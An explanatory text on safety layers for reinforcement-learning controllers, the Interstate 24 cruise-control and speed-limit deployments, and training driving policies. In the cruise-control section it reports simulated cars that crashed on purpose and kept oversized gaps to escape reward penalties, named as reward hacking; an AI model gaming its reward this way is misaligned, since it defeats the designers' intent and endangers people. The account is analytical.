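A one-step check is not enough for underfloor heating, because heat takes two hours to come up through the floor. Suppose a flat must not fall below 19 °C. The heating is off, the floor is cold, and the room is at 19.6 °C and losing 0.2 °C every quarter-hour. The check predicts 19.4 °C and allows the heating to stay off, then does the same at 19.4 and 19.2 °C. At 19.0 °C it predicts a violation and switches the heating to full power, but the room still falls to 17.4 °C before the heat arrives. The heating had to start at 20.6 °C, when a one-step check would still have allowed it to stay off.

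The projection formula shows the same failure. With a single command, the correction equals the predicted violation divided by $g$. If one kilowatt warms the room by only 0.01 °C in the next quarter-hour, a predicted shortfall of 0.2 °C requires a correction of 20 kW, which a domestic heat pump is unlikely to be able to supply.

A layer for such a system has to check whether the system can still be kept safe after the next state. Control theorists call a set of states controlled-invariant if, from every state in it, some available action keeps the system inside. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a safe action as one that cannot lead out of the largest such set within the limits. For the flat, the set depends on the temperatures of the room and the floor. A room at 19.5 °C is in the set if the floor is warm, but not if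 it is cold.

### Four ways of looking further ahead

A formal shield works out the set of safe states in advance, using a simplified model with finitely many states. Krasowski and colleagues describe an early version by Alshiekh and colleagues from 2018. Engineers write the safety requirement in temporal logic, a notation for rules about sequences of events, such as "after a stop, the compressor stays off for ten minutes". Software combines the rule with the model and finds the states from which the controller can always obey the rule. In operation, the policy submits a ranked list of actions and the shield runs the highest-ranked safe one. The guarantee has no time limit, as long as the simplified model covers everything the real system can do. But the model grows very quickly as variables are added. Four temperatures, each divided into 50 steps, already give 6.25 million states.

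Control barrier functions avoid the list of states. The engineer finds a function $h(s)$ that is positive inside a safe set and zero on its edge, and the layer changes the command as little as possible while keeping

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\alpha h$$

The closer the system is to the edge of the set, the more slowly it may approach it. For the battery, $h = 9.5 - E$, so the condition becomes $P \leq \alpha\,(9.5 - E)$. With $\alpha = 2$ per hour, the battery may charge at up to 3 kW when it holds 8 kWh, but at no more than 1 kW when it holds 9 kWh. The layer needs a bound on disturbances and equations for how the state changes, in which the command appears linearly. Given these, the system stays in the set.

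Finding $h$ is the hard part. For underfloor heating, $h$ must include the floor temperature as well as the room's margin above 19 °C, because power heats the floor before the room. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) adds that barrier functions do not guarantee that the equipment can deliver the command.

A predictive filter, by contrast, searches for a way out afresh at every step. Starting from the policy's command $a$, it solves

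$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{L-1}} \|a - a_0\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{l+1} = f(s_l, a_l), \quad s_l \text{ within limits}, \quad s_L \in M$$

and sends only $a_0$. This is model predictive control with a different goal, since the planner tries to leave the policy's command alone and ignores cost. $M$ is a set of states in which a known controller can hold the system indefinitely. For the flat, it might contain the states in which both room and floor are warm enough for the ordinary thermostat to cope. The horizon $L$ has to be longer than the two hours the floor needs. If the filter finds no plan at some step, it can carry out the rest of the previous one. The guarantee again needs a model and a bound on disturbances, here the coldest weather and the longest open window.

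Handing over to a fallback controller takes the least design work. The layer discards the unsafe command and lets a trusted controller act instead. It still needs a rule for when to do this, and Oh and colleagues compare two. Their rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback, and accepts the action only if the simulation ends in a state known to be safe. For example, a car can use this filter to check whether it could still brake in time after accelerating for another half-second. Their value-based filter uses a trained network instead of a simulation to assess whether the state is safe.

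In two simulated driving tasks, each with five training runs, the rollout filter allowed no violations. The value-based filter allowed some, though fewer than CPO or unfiltered training. The rollout filter had an advantage in these tasks because a stationary car was always safe, which is not true in a motorway lane. The rollout filter also needs a fallback that works and an accurate simulator that runs while the car is driving. Some newer systems learn the fallback as well. The robots in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) search for a nearby action that a trained network rates as safe and, if they find none, switch to a learned fallback policy. This approach handles systems too complex for exact methods, but its guarantee depends on networks that can be wrong.

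### What can go wrong in the layer

All these guarantees depend on the model matching the real equipment. If the battery's gauge reads 9.0 kWh when the battery holds 9.3 kWh, the corrected order of 2 kW takes the true level to 9.8 kWh. The usual remedy is to add a margin by lowering the limit in software. With that limit at 9.2 kWh, the layer cuts the order to 0.8 kW, and the true level stops at 9.5 kWh. When the gauge is right, 0.3 kWh of storage goes unused.

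Choosing the margin takes judgement, even for specialists. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured how far a real drone strayed from their model's predictions. The worst error was 0.127, but the data had many outliers, so they designed the filter for 0.052, the mean plus three standard deviations. This was a sensible choice, but it means the strict guarantee doesn't cover the worst errors they measured. A layer can at least include a check for such errors. Krasowski and colleagues describe a cruise-control design by Fulton and Platzer with a second monitor that compares recent behaviour with the model's predictions.

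Sometimes no safe action exists, for example when a flat is already too cold on the day of installation, and a strict filter would find no solution. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let their filter exceed the limits at a steep penalty, so that it always returned a command. As a result, about 0.2% of steps in simulated training broke a limit. Designers have to decide in advance what the filter sends in such cases, because otherwise the solver returns an error instead of a command.

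A safety layer can also be too restrictive. Other drivers are unpredictable, and a layer that allows for everything they could do may approve very few actions. Krasowski gives the example of a car at a city intersection whose only verifiable action is to stand still. Designers often respond by weakening the requirement to "legal safety", which excludes collisions that other road users cause. The car can then move, but the proof no longer rules out injuries.

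### Training with the layer on, or adding it afterwards

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained policies to fly a simulated drone in a figure eight, some with a predictive filter on and some without. They then tested each policy with the filter on and off. The highest possible return was 250.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
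| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 83% |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210 | 222 | 67% |
| Filter on, correction weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 0.2% |
| Filter on, correction weight 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.2% |
| Filter on, correction weight 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.2% |
| Filter on, correction weight 100 | 202 | 202 | 0.2% |

The correction weight sets how much reward the policy loses when the filter changes its command. Policies trained with low weights flew best of all with the filter on but could barely follow the path without it. At a weight of 10, the average return held up when the filter was removed, though returns varied widely between tests. Every type of policy broke limits once the filter was off.

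By contrast, a policy trained without the filter keeps choosing actions that the filter has to correct. This can cause "chattering", a rapid alternation between the policy's attempts and the filter's corrections. Here, chattering reduced the return by 5 to 10%. Training with the filter on avoided this loss, but it outperformed the best filter-free training by only 2%. On a real drone, it outperformed training with no penalty by 20% and training with a simple violation penalty by about 1.5%.

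In theory, a filter need not reduce performance. Oh and colleagues prove that a policy trained to the optimum behind a perfect filter, and run with that filter still on, collects as much reward as the best policy that never breaks a limit. A perfect filter blocks every action that would leave the largest safe set and allows all others. In practice, filters are more cautious than that and training stops short of the optimum. The theorem implies that lost performance comes from these two shortcomings rather than from filtering itself.

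Training falls short partly because projection turns different commands into the same action. At 9 kWh, commands of 3, 4 and 8 kW all become 2 kW and earn the same reward, so the reward gives the policy no basis for choosing between them. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing and compare remedies in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. The usual remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward, proportional to the square of the correction. With a weight of 1, the penalty is 1 for the 3 kW command and 36 for the 8 kW command, which pushes the policy back towards commands that need no correction.

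One of the four simulated tasks was a building with a battery, a heat pump and underfloor heating, in which the layer kept the room between 18 and 24 °C. Without a penalty, a policy trained with the actor–critic method TD3 needed about 17 corrections a day. A penalty weight of 0.1 reduced this to 3 and a weight of 1 to none, but the average return fell from −16 to −19 and −23 respectively. With A2C, whose policy samples actions from a learned distribution, a weight of 2 cut the corrections from 17 to 2 without lowering the return. Returns varied so much between tests that these differences in return are only suggestive.

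Markgraf and colleagues also tried building the projection into the policy itself, so that training could calculate how each correction changes with the command. On its own, this did worse than treating the projection as part of the environment. Adding a second network to predict future corrections gave TD3 its best average return in the building task, about −12.6, but training took twelve times as long. That policy still needed 12 to 15 corrections a day, so the number of corrections is a poor measure of a controller's performance.

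A safety layer that overrides most of the learned controller's actions is largely controlling the equipment itself. In one pendulum experiment in *Learning When to Act* (2026), the safety layer overrode 80.6% of steps, and the learned controller had become little more than a conventional linear one. Infrequent overrides do not prove that the learned policy can work without the safety layer. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), which trains a controller for a drifting car, corrections became rarer during training, but only a simulator test with the filter off would show what the policy does alone.

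Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, projection and replacement on a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms with ten runs each. None of the three methods broke a limit, but the unprotected policies kept doing so even after their training had settled. Replacing unsafe commands with randomly chosen safe ones gave a higher average return than projection or masking, though masking's result may be due as much to the simple form they used as to the method itself. They also tested which command to record in the training data. Recording the proposed command and adding a penalty gave the best results, whereas *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends learning from the executed command.

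A controller that learns in an occupied building needs the safety layer from the first day. In a simulator, the designer can train with the layer or add it afterwards. Training with Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' filter made each step about five times slower, but the policy needed far fewer steps to become useful. Adding the layer afterwards is reasonable for an existing policy if its designers measure the loss in performance and check for chattering. A policy that trained with the layer should never run without it, so if the layer crashes or loses its sensor, the fallback controller has to replace both the layer and the policy.

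## Learned cruise control and speed limits on a public highway

In November 2022, researchers let a learned policy adjust the cruise control of about 100 cars in rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24, near Nashville, Tennessee. They wanted to save fuel for everyone on the road by smoothing out stop-and-go waves. A wave starts when one driver brakes and the next brakes slightly harder, and grows as it passes back through the traffic. A car that leaves a larger gap and holds a steady speed can absorb the wave, so the drivers behind it may not have to stop. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the test and cites an earlier experiment on a circular road, in which one car with a hand-written controller cut fuel use by 20 to 40%.

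### Five versions of the reward

The team trained its policy in a single-lane simulator. A lead car replayed the speeds from a real drive on Interstate 24, and the controlled car followed it, with a line of simulated human drivers behind. The simulated drivers overreacted slightly, so traffic waves grew as they do on the road. The first four versions of the controller chose the car's acceleration, while version 5 chose settings for the car's own cruise control.

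| Version | Reward at each step | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $-c_0E - c_1a^2$ | Crashes and very large gaps |
| 2 | $1 - c_0E - c_1a^2 - c_2I$ | Still crashes; most controllers increase fuel use |
| 3 | $1 - c_0\sum_i E_i - c_1a^2 - c_2I$ | No crashes, but always the largest gap allowed |
| 4 | $1 - c_0\sum_i E_i - c_1a^2 - c_2I - c_3h$ | Reasonable gaps |
| 5 | $1 - c_1a^2 - c_2(v - v_{sp})^2 - \frac{c_3}{n}\sum_i E_i - c_4I$ | Reasonable gaps; used on the road |

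Here $E$ is the rate of fuel use, $a$ the acceleration, $v$ the speed and $h$ the gap to the car in front. $I$ is 1 when the gap is outside a permitted range and 0 otherwise, and the $c$'s are weights that differ between versions.

With version 1, a car could only lose points. If it loses 0.1 points per step and 1,000 steps remain, it will lose 100 points by driving on, ignoring discounting, but no more points if it crashes and ends the run. Jang and colleagues report that the simulated cars did crash to avoid penalties. The cars also opened very large gaps, which saved fuel according to the energy model.

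Version 2 added a penalty for leaving the permitted range of gaps and a reward of one point per step, so that the controlled car could gain points by staying on the road. But the car still lost points on any step whose penalties totaled more than 1, and the crashes continued. The controlled car saved fuel in only a few cases, and the traffic as a whole did not save fuel in any of them.

Version 3 counted the fuel used by the controlled car and the 24 cars behind it, so the policy no longer gained by saving fuel in ways that made the other cars use more. It also had a longer horizon, because a smoother drive takes time to benefit the cars further back. The crashes stopped, and the policy no longer tended to bring the car to a halt, which would be the best strategy if only fuel counted. Fuel economy rose by 20% for the simulated traffic and 27% for the controlled car. Version 3 also received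 the recent speeds of the car in front as an input, so the results don't show which of these changes ended the crashes.

The policy still kept the largest gap it could. Version 4 subtracted a little from the reward for every metre of gap, which fixed this without losing any fuel savings. Version 4 also received a target speed, $v_{sp}$, from a "speed planner", a server that uses traffic data to suggest speeds for the road ahead. Version 5 replaced the distance penalty with a penalty for departing from that target. A car under cruise control opens a very large gap mainly by driving more slowly than the traffic, so the new penalty discourages much the same behaviour.

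This is the kind of reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues described. The team found it by watching the simulated cars. They could not have found it from the reward alone, because a policy that crashed early could score higher than one that kept driving.

### The failsafe and the car's own cruise control

In the simulator, the acceleration-based controller had a failsafe that overruled the policy when a collision seemed close. It compares the gap with an adjusted difference in speed:

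$$\Delta v = v\left(1 + \tfrac{4}{30}\right) + 1 - v_{\text{lead}}, \qquad \text{brake at 3 m/s}^2 \text{ if } \Delta v > 0 \text{ and } \frac{h}{\Delta v} \leq 6 \text{ s}$$

The adjustment matters when both cars travel at the same speed. If both are doing 30 m/s, the difference in speed is zero, so even a one-metre gap would pass an ordinary time-to-collision check. The formula treats the following car as if it were doing 35 m/s, which makes the difference 5 m/s. The failsafe then brakes at any gap of 30 metres or less, the distance each car covers in one second.

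A 30-metre gap is not enough for every emergency. A car travelling at 30 m/s needs 150 metres to stop if it brakes at 3 m/s². If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 56 metres, so the follower has only 86 metres, including the gap. The failsafe prevents a collision from 30 metres behind only if the car in front brakes at no more than about 3.75 m/s². Jang and colleagues call the failsafe a soft constraint that improves training in simulation, and they note that a car on the road has many other failsafes. The reward also penalised the policy for triggering the failsafe, much as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues penalised corrections to their drone.

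On the road, the policy chose a maximum speed and one of three following gaps, roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds, and the manufacturer's adaptive cruise control accelerated and braked to keep within that speed and maintain the gap. At 30 m/s, the gaps are about 36, 45 and 60 metres, all longer than the failsafe's 30 metres.

The team chose this arrangement mainly because it could command acceleration directly on only a few vehicles but could change cruise-control settings on nearly 100. The arrangement also meant that the occupants' protection depended on the car's stock safety functions instead of a neural network. Control was less precise, however, because the policy could influence acceleration only through the settings. To suit as many types of vehicle as possible, the team also removed the distance to the car in front from the policy's inputs, although the cruise control still measured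 it.

A policy with so little authority can still choose a bad speed. In simulated free-flowing traffic, the network that worked best in congestion slowed traffic by 28 to 34%, so the team used it only below 60 mph (97 km/h) and trained another for higher speeds. After feedback from drivers, the team also clipped the speed setting to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the past second, and then to between 20 and 73 mph. A car averaging 60 mph over that second can't receive a setting below 45 mph. But the permitted range moves down as the car slows, so only the 20 mph floor permanently limits how low the setting can go.

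### The test week

Before the test, the team checked that the software in the cars gave the same outputs as the original network for the same inputs. The team then drove on the highway with a laptop connected and found many bugs. During the test week, it tried out the next day's version on a few "experimental" cars while the main fleet ran the current one. All the cars had trained human drivers.

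On Monday 14 November, more than 80 cars used ordinary cruise control and five used the learned controller. In those five, the speed planner supplied only default values, and the speed setting jumped to 59 mph when a car stood still. Bad weather kept the main fleet off the road on Tuesday. On Wednesday, more than 80 cars ran the learned controller, but the planner's server was offline for about ten minutes. Some cars also registered the eastbound road as the westbound one, where the controller was supposed to work. On Thursday, the planner responded slowly or not at all because a database query had grown too large. Friday was the only day with all 100 cars and no recorded problem.

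Most of these faults came from the software around the network. A simulator that supplies a perfect target speed at every step can't show how a policy behaves when the server stops responding, so tests need to include missing and outdated inputs as well as difficult traffic.

### How much fuel it saved

In simulations where 4% of the cars were controlled, fuel savings depended heavily on traffic conditions. When a traffic wave passed through, the controller raised average fuel economy from 37.9 miles per gallon to between 46.0 and 49.2, depending on the planner. The gain was only about 3% at a bottleneck and 9.1% in a replay of recorded congestion. There was no gain in free-flowing traffic.

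The field evidence is weaker, because nobody knows how much fuel the same traffic would have used without the controlled cars. Jang and colleagues consider it unreliable to compare one day with another, because traffic varies so much. They used I-24 MOTION, a system of 276 cameras along 4.2 miles of the highway, to compare vehicles close behind a controlled car with vehicles further back, and found that speeds varied less close behind. In slower traffic on Friday morning, a measure of the combined spread of speed and acceleration was 10.2 within 300 metres of a controlled car and 14.4 between 300 and 600 metres. This is consistent with smoothing, but the controlled cars may also have been in different traffic from the start.

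Fuel use was also lower close behind the controlled cars, but that result is harder to interpret. The figures come from an energy model and give fuel per unit of time, and the vehicles close behind were also driving more slowly. A slower car can burn less fuel per second but just as much per mile. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a later account of the Berkeley researchers' work, reports energy savings of 15–20% around the controlled cars. That figure doesn't cover all traffic on the highway, and it too lacks a baseline without controlled cars.

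### Learned speed limits on the same road

On 8 March 2024, a learned controller that sets speed limits went into daily service on Interstate 24. Every 30 seconds, it updates the limits on 67 overhead gantries covering both directions of a 17-mile (27 km) stretch. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment*, count about 35 million decisions in its first six months, affecting 28 million trips. The gantries had been in use since June 2023 under a rule-based controller that displayed limits close to the actual traffic speed.

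All the gantries share one policy. Each uses the traffic speed and the share of time that vehicles occupy the road at its own sensor and at the next one upstream, together with the limit chosen for the next gantry downstream. The policy works backwards from the far end of the road, so each choice can take account of the one ahead. It chooses between 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 mph, and its reward is

$$r = w_a r_a + w_s r_s + w_m r_m$$

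The adaptability term $r_a$ penalises high limits in congestion, the safety term $r_s$ favours a gradual slowdown before a queue, and the mobility term $r_m$ favours high limits when traffic allows.

Zhang and colleagues trained the policy with eight gantries on a simulated seven-mile stretch, where a merging lane caused a jam. They assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs. They then tested the policy with 34 gantries and different levels of obedience. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also measured part of the simulation gap. The policy's inputs differed more between the simulator and the road than from day to day on the road.

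Several rules limit what the signs can display. US standards allow the limit to fall by at most 10 mph from one gantry to the next, and action masking enforces this before the policy chooses. If the next gantry downstream shows 30 mph, this one can show only 30 or 40. Other rules change the choice afterwards:

- If the policy chooses 70 mph in dense traffic, the software rounds the actual traffic speed up to the next multiple of ten. Traffic moving at 43 mph gets a limit of 50. A similar correction applies when the policy chooses 30.
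- No gantry may exceed the maximum for its stretch of road, which in some places is 55 or 65 mph.
- A single gantry may not show a higher limit than the gantries on both sides of it. A sequence of 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 50, 50.

These are all action constraints, so the software can guarantee them before any sign changes, but it cannot guarantee how drivers respond. *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (Gu and Han, 2025), a study for the state's transport department, found that compliance was lowest in the fast lane, especially among morning commuters heading into Nashville.

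### What the 98% figure counts

Zhang and colleagues report that up to 98% of the policy's decisions reached the signs without an override. The full results vary with the gantries and the time of day:

| Decisions without an override | All gantries, all day | All gantries, peak hours | Gantries with a 70 mph maximum, all day | Gantries with a 70 mph maximum, peak hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westbound | 81.3% | 78.4% | 98.4% | 93.0% |
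| Eastbound | 87.4% | 84.4% | 97.6% | 86.5% |

The 98% figure excludes ten gantries with lower maximum limits. On an empty road, the policy chooses 70 mph there and the software reduces it. These corrections are constant but mean little. The difference between the all-day and peak-hour figures matters more, because traffic flows freely for much of the day and 70 mph is the obvious choice, so the all-day average includes many easy decisions. At the eastbound peak, the software changed more than one decision in eight even on the 70 mph gantries, mostly to bring the limit closer to the actual traffic speed.

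The figure also counts every choice made after masking as the policy's own, so it doesn't show how often the network would have broken the 10 mph rule without the mask. Anyone who publishes an override rate should report masked choices separately and give a rate for the hours when the controller needs to act.

### The open-loop trial

From January to 8 March 2024, the learned policy ran in shadow mode, receiving live data from the road without displaying its speed limits on the signs. During this trial, the team could check for rule violations, measure reaction times, and adjust the algorithm if its behaviour was unsatisfactory. New software versions also go through about a month of testing on live data, followed by a checklist of responses in the traffic centre's own system.

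To measure reaction times, Zhang and colleagues labelled 546 unusual traffic jams between 1 January and 20 June 2024, partly from the trial and partly from live operation. The learned policy lowered the speed limit on average less than a minute after a jam began, compared with 2.15 minutes for the rule-based controller. The traffic management centre recorded the jams more than nine minutes after they began. When the limits drop unexpectedly, some staff now suspect an incident and check the cameras.

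Once the learned policy was live, it swapped roles with the rule-based controller, which then ran in shadow mode. Over 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, Zhang and colleagues checked whether drivers who were about to slow below 30 mph had passed a sign showing 30. With the learned policy, 88.6% had, compared with 74.4% who would have with the rule-based controller. False warnings were about equally rare, at 1.6% and 1.7% respectively. This is the best evidence that the learned policy improves on its predecessor, because both controllers received the same data.

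The choice of measuring instrument affected the results almost as much as the choice of controller. When Zhang and colleagues used the roadside radar that supplies the policy's inputs, the learned policy scored 98.0% instead of 88.6%. Evaluating a controller with its own sensors can overstate its performance. In this case, the radar data are averages over time and across lanes, so they miss short slowdowns that the cameras record.

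An open-loop trial can't show whether drivers slow down or whether their reactions create new jams. This limitation matters less for speed limit signs than it would for a car's brakes, because a sign affects traffic only as far as drivers obey it. But it still means comparing warnings can't show whether the new limits prevent crashes.

### Crashes before and after

Zhang and colleagues also report that the crash rate was 26% lower in the year after the gantries went live in June 2023 than in the year before. This figure covers the whole variable speed limit system and doesn't compare the learned policy with any other algorithm. Both controllers were used in the year after, and the learned one ran for only about three and a half months.

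The calculation separates crashes under lowered speed limits from crashes under maximum limits. For the year before, Zhang and colleagues worked out when the system would have lowered the limits. Crashes under lowered limits fell 14%, from 18.4 to 15.8 a month, while crashes under maximum limits rose 12%, from 23.6 to 26.5. The 26% figure appears to be the sum of those two changes. Total crashes barely changed, from 42.0 to 42.3 a month, although traffic grew by 6.6%. USDOT's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) uses the 14% figure instead. Secondary crashes, which happen in the aftermath of an earlier crash, halved from 7.2 to 3.6 a month.

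Crashes fell by 25% early on under the rule-based controller, before the learned policy was in use. Slides from the Tennessee Department of Transportation, TDOT (2023), which use a different way of counting crashes, show 204 in the first two months with the gantries, against 272 in the same period of 2022.

Gu and Han made a stronger comparison by using other highways around Nashville to estimate how many crashes would have happened without the gantries. Rear-end crashes were 14.0% below that estimate, and crashes with only property damage were 3.8% below it. Their headline figure for serious injuries is an 18.1% fall, but their own table lists 34 serious-injury crashes, more than the 29 predicted. However, peak-hour congestion lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer than before, and westbound delay per mile rose from 0.96 to 1.36 minutes. Gu and Han suggest that cautious speed limits contributed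 to the longer congestion, but westbound traffic also grew. Their study covers the lane signs as well as the speed limits and doesn't separate the two controllers either.

### Whether the system still runs

*ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (Castro and Barbour, 2025) lists the software that runs the learned policy as in full-time use in July 2025, which is the latest dated confirmation. TDOT's project page, *Interstate 24 SMART Corridor*, describes a team managing the corridor, but it doesn't say when, and the description would fit either controller. The federal summary of July 2026 covers operation only up to the end of 2024.

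Castro and Barbour add that the software no longer needs simulation and now learns from real traffic. But Zhang and colleagues describe a policy trained in simulation and then deployed, with 16 software releases by December 2024. If the operators have since retrained the policy on road data, they would need to measure its override rates and warning scores again, because the 2024 figures come from an earlier controller.

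## Training a policy to drive in city traffic

A policy for city traffic has to steer as well as choose a speed, and it must respond to traffic lights, oncoming cars and pedestrians. It usually outputs a planned path for the next few seconds, which a conventional controller follows. Most developers first train the policy to copy human drivers, because recordings are plentiful and developers don't have to define good driving. They then use reinforcement learning to correct the remaining faults.

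### Why copying is not enough

Copying human drivers works as long as the car stays in situations like those in the recordings. Suppose a copied policy steers half a degree away from the lane's direction at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The car moves sideways 13 centimetres a second, so after five seconds it is 65 centimetres off course and heading towards the kerb. Human drivers correct such errors much earlier, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover, and the policy's next decision is likely to be worse. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) add in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a study led by Waymo, that dangerous moments are rare in the recordings and that what the human did in them may not be worth copying.

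The usual training loss measures only the distance between the planned path and the recorded one. If a driver brakes hard behind a stopped lorry, plans that stop three metres earlier or three metres later have the same error, although the later one may hit the lorry. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this asymmetry and notes that a slight sideways error while overtaking can also cause a crash.

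A planner can therefore match recordings closely and still drive badly. In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a published planner called VAD in closed loop on 220 simulated routes. It completed 56% of the average route and had 117 collisions. Without changing the planner, they added a safety layer that proposes alternative paths, checks them against the predicted movements of other road users and keeps a backup. Completion rose to 72% and collisions fell to 97, so the policy itself still needs a lot of improvement. The layer also depends on the predictions it uses. When an offline check required paths to avoid every movement with a probability of at least 10%, instead of only the most likely one, the share of situations with no acceptable path rose from 11% to 23%.

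### From recordings to a fine-tuned policy

*AXE* describes a challenge entry from the Korean university KAIST that went through the whole sequence. The team first trained a network to score 8,192 fixed four-second candidate paths, obtained by grouping similar recorded drives. The network learned to give higher scores to paths closer to the recorded one and to predict whether a path would cause a collision, leave the road or make progress.

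The next step was a closed-loop simulator. The team used AlpaSim, from the chip maker Nvidia, which rebuilds recorded street scenes in three dimensions and can render what the cameras would have seen from a different position. It trained on 1,761 scenes and kept 441 for validation. The reward at each step was

$$r_t = RC_t \cdot LD_t - Cor_t - T_t$$

where $RC$ is progress along the route and $LD$ is alignment with it, both between 0 and 1. $Cor$ is a penalty for being one to four metres off to the side. $T$ is 1 after a collision or after leaving the road, which also ends the run. Multiplying the first two terms means that a car can't make up for driving far off its line by covering more distance.

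Finally, the team fine-tuned the policy with this reward. To keep it close to the copied policy, the team froze the original 48.3 million parameters, trained only 0.54 million added ones, and applied a penalty of 0.02 times the KL divergence between the new and old action probabilities.

Lu and colleagues instead kept the human recordings in the objective throughout training:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

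The second term is high when the policy gives a high probability to what drivers did in the recordings $D$. In situations that don't appear in $D$, this term has little influence, so the policy learns mainly from the reward.

Shang and colleagues train on pairs of paths. From a set of candidates, they pick a preferred path $a_w$ that is safe and similar to the human one, and a rejected path $a_l$ that looks human but has a low safety score. The loss is

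$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(a_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the policy from before fine-tuning, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets the scale. Training raises the probability of the safe path relative to the unsafe one, and the pressure fades once the two are far apart. On a benchmark called NAVSIM, the method scored 90.0, compared with 88.1 for the best earlier imitation method and 94.8 for human driving.

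### Waymo's 2022 experiment

Lu and colleagues had recordings of more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Their reward covered only safety:

$$r = \min(d_c - 1,\, 0) + \text{clip}(-1 - d_e,\, -2,\, 0)$$

Here $d_c$ is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and $d_e$ is the distance to the road edge, negative while the car is on the road. A car 40 centimetres from a parked van loses 0.6 points per step. The reward has no terms for traffic lights, lanes or progress, which the policy was supposed to learn about from the human drivers.

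Because dangerous situations are rare, the researchers trained a classifier to predict which driving segments would end in a collision or near miss when an existing planner drove them. All methods did best when trained on the most difficult 10% of segments. The table gives the results for that training set. A segment counts as a failure if the car collides or leaves the road at least once.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
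|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded actions | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Copying whole drives in the simulator (MGAIL) | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only (SAC) | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Copying plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The paper reports a 38% reduction in failures on the hardest segments, from 4.21% to 2.59%. Over all segments, the combined method did no better than MGAIL and drove less distance, so some of the improvement may come from driving more cautiously. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress restored much of the distance without a major loss of safety, but a large one made the driving worse. Reinforcement learning alone produced swerving and abrupt acceleration, and it failed more often than any other method on ordinary segments.

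Some of the remaining failures were caused by the simulator. Other road users replayed their recorded movements whatever the car did, so if the car slowed more than the original driver had, the vehicle behind could hit it without braking. Such collisions made up 15 of 40 failures of the combined method, compared with 6 of 40 for MGAIL. The combined method still failed in 2.81% of ten-second segments, or about once every six minutes. The experiment showed that a simple reward can correct weaknesses of copying in difficult moments, but the resulting policy was far from fit for the road.

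### Self-play

In self-play, copies of one policy control all the cars in the simulator, so the traffic reacts to what each car does. According to *TerraZero* (2026), self-play is attractive because the traffic improves along with the policy, so the situations get harder without anyone designing them. The best-known example is Gigaflow (2025), which used no recordings of human driving. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that it trained for ten days and covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. *SHRED* (2026) notes that the same policy also controlled the pedestrians and cyclists, who moved according to the same equations as the cars.

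Gigaflow reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. The other road users were also trained through self-play, so the figure is weak evidence of how the policy would perform in traffic that behaves differently. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) cite the figure in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* as their reason for trying self-play in Tartu, Estonia, where they eventually want to run such a policy on a real car.

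They trained on a detailed map of the city, with 32 vehicles at a time in an area 200 metres square. As in Gigaflow, they gave each vehicle different reward weights, so that some drivers put avoiding collisions above everything else and others gave it little weight. They also changed each vehicle's steering and acceleration by up to 10% without giving the policy the true values. This is a common way to prepare a policy for the simulation gap, and without it the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, a more realistic simulator.

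On one set of CARLA routes, their two policies scored 29 and 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and, unlike Gigaflow, had not trained on CARLA's maps. All these policies received the exact positions of other road users, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes training on rendered camera images instead, then adapting the vision component to real images and evaluating on real-world benchmarks.

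### Fine-tuning a larger model in closed loop

*CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model that takes camera images and written instructions and has learned to drive from 3.1 million recorded samples. The reinforcement learning policy only corrects this model's plan. It can move the path sideways at four points ahead of the car and change the target speed, with limits on the result. For example, if the plan heads for a parked van at 8 m/s, the policy might shift the path half a metre to the left and lower the target speed by 2 m/s.

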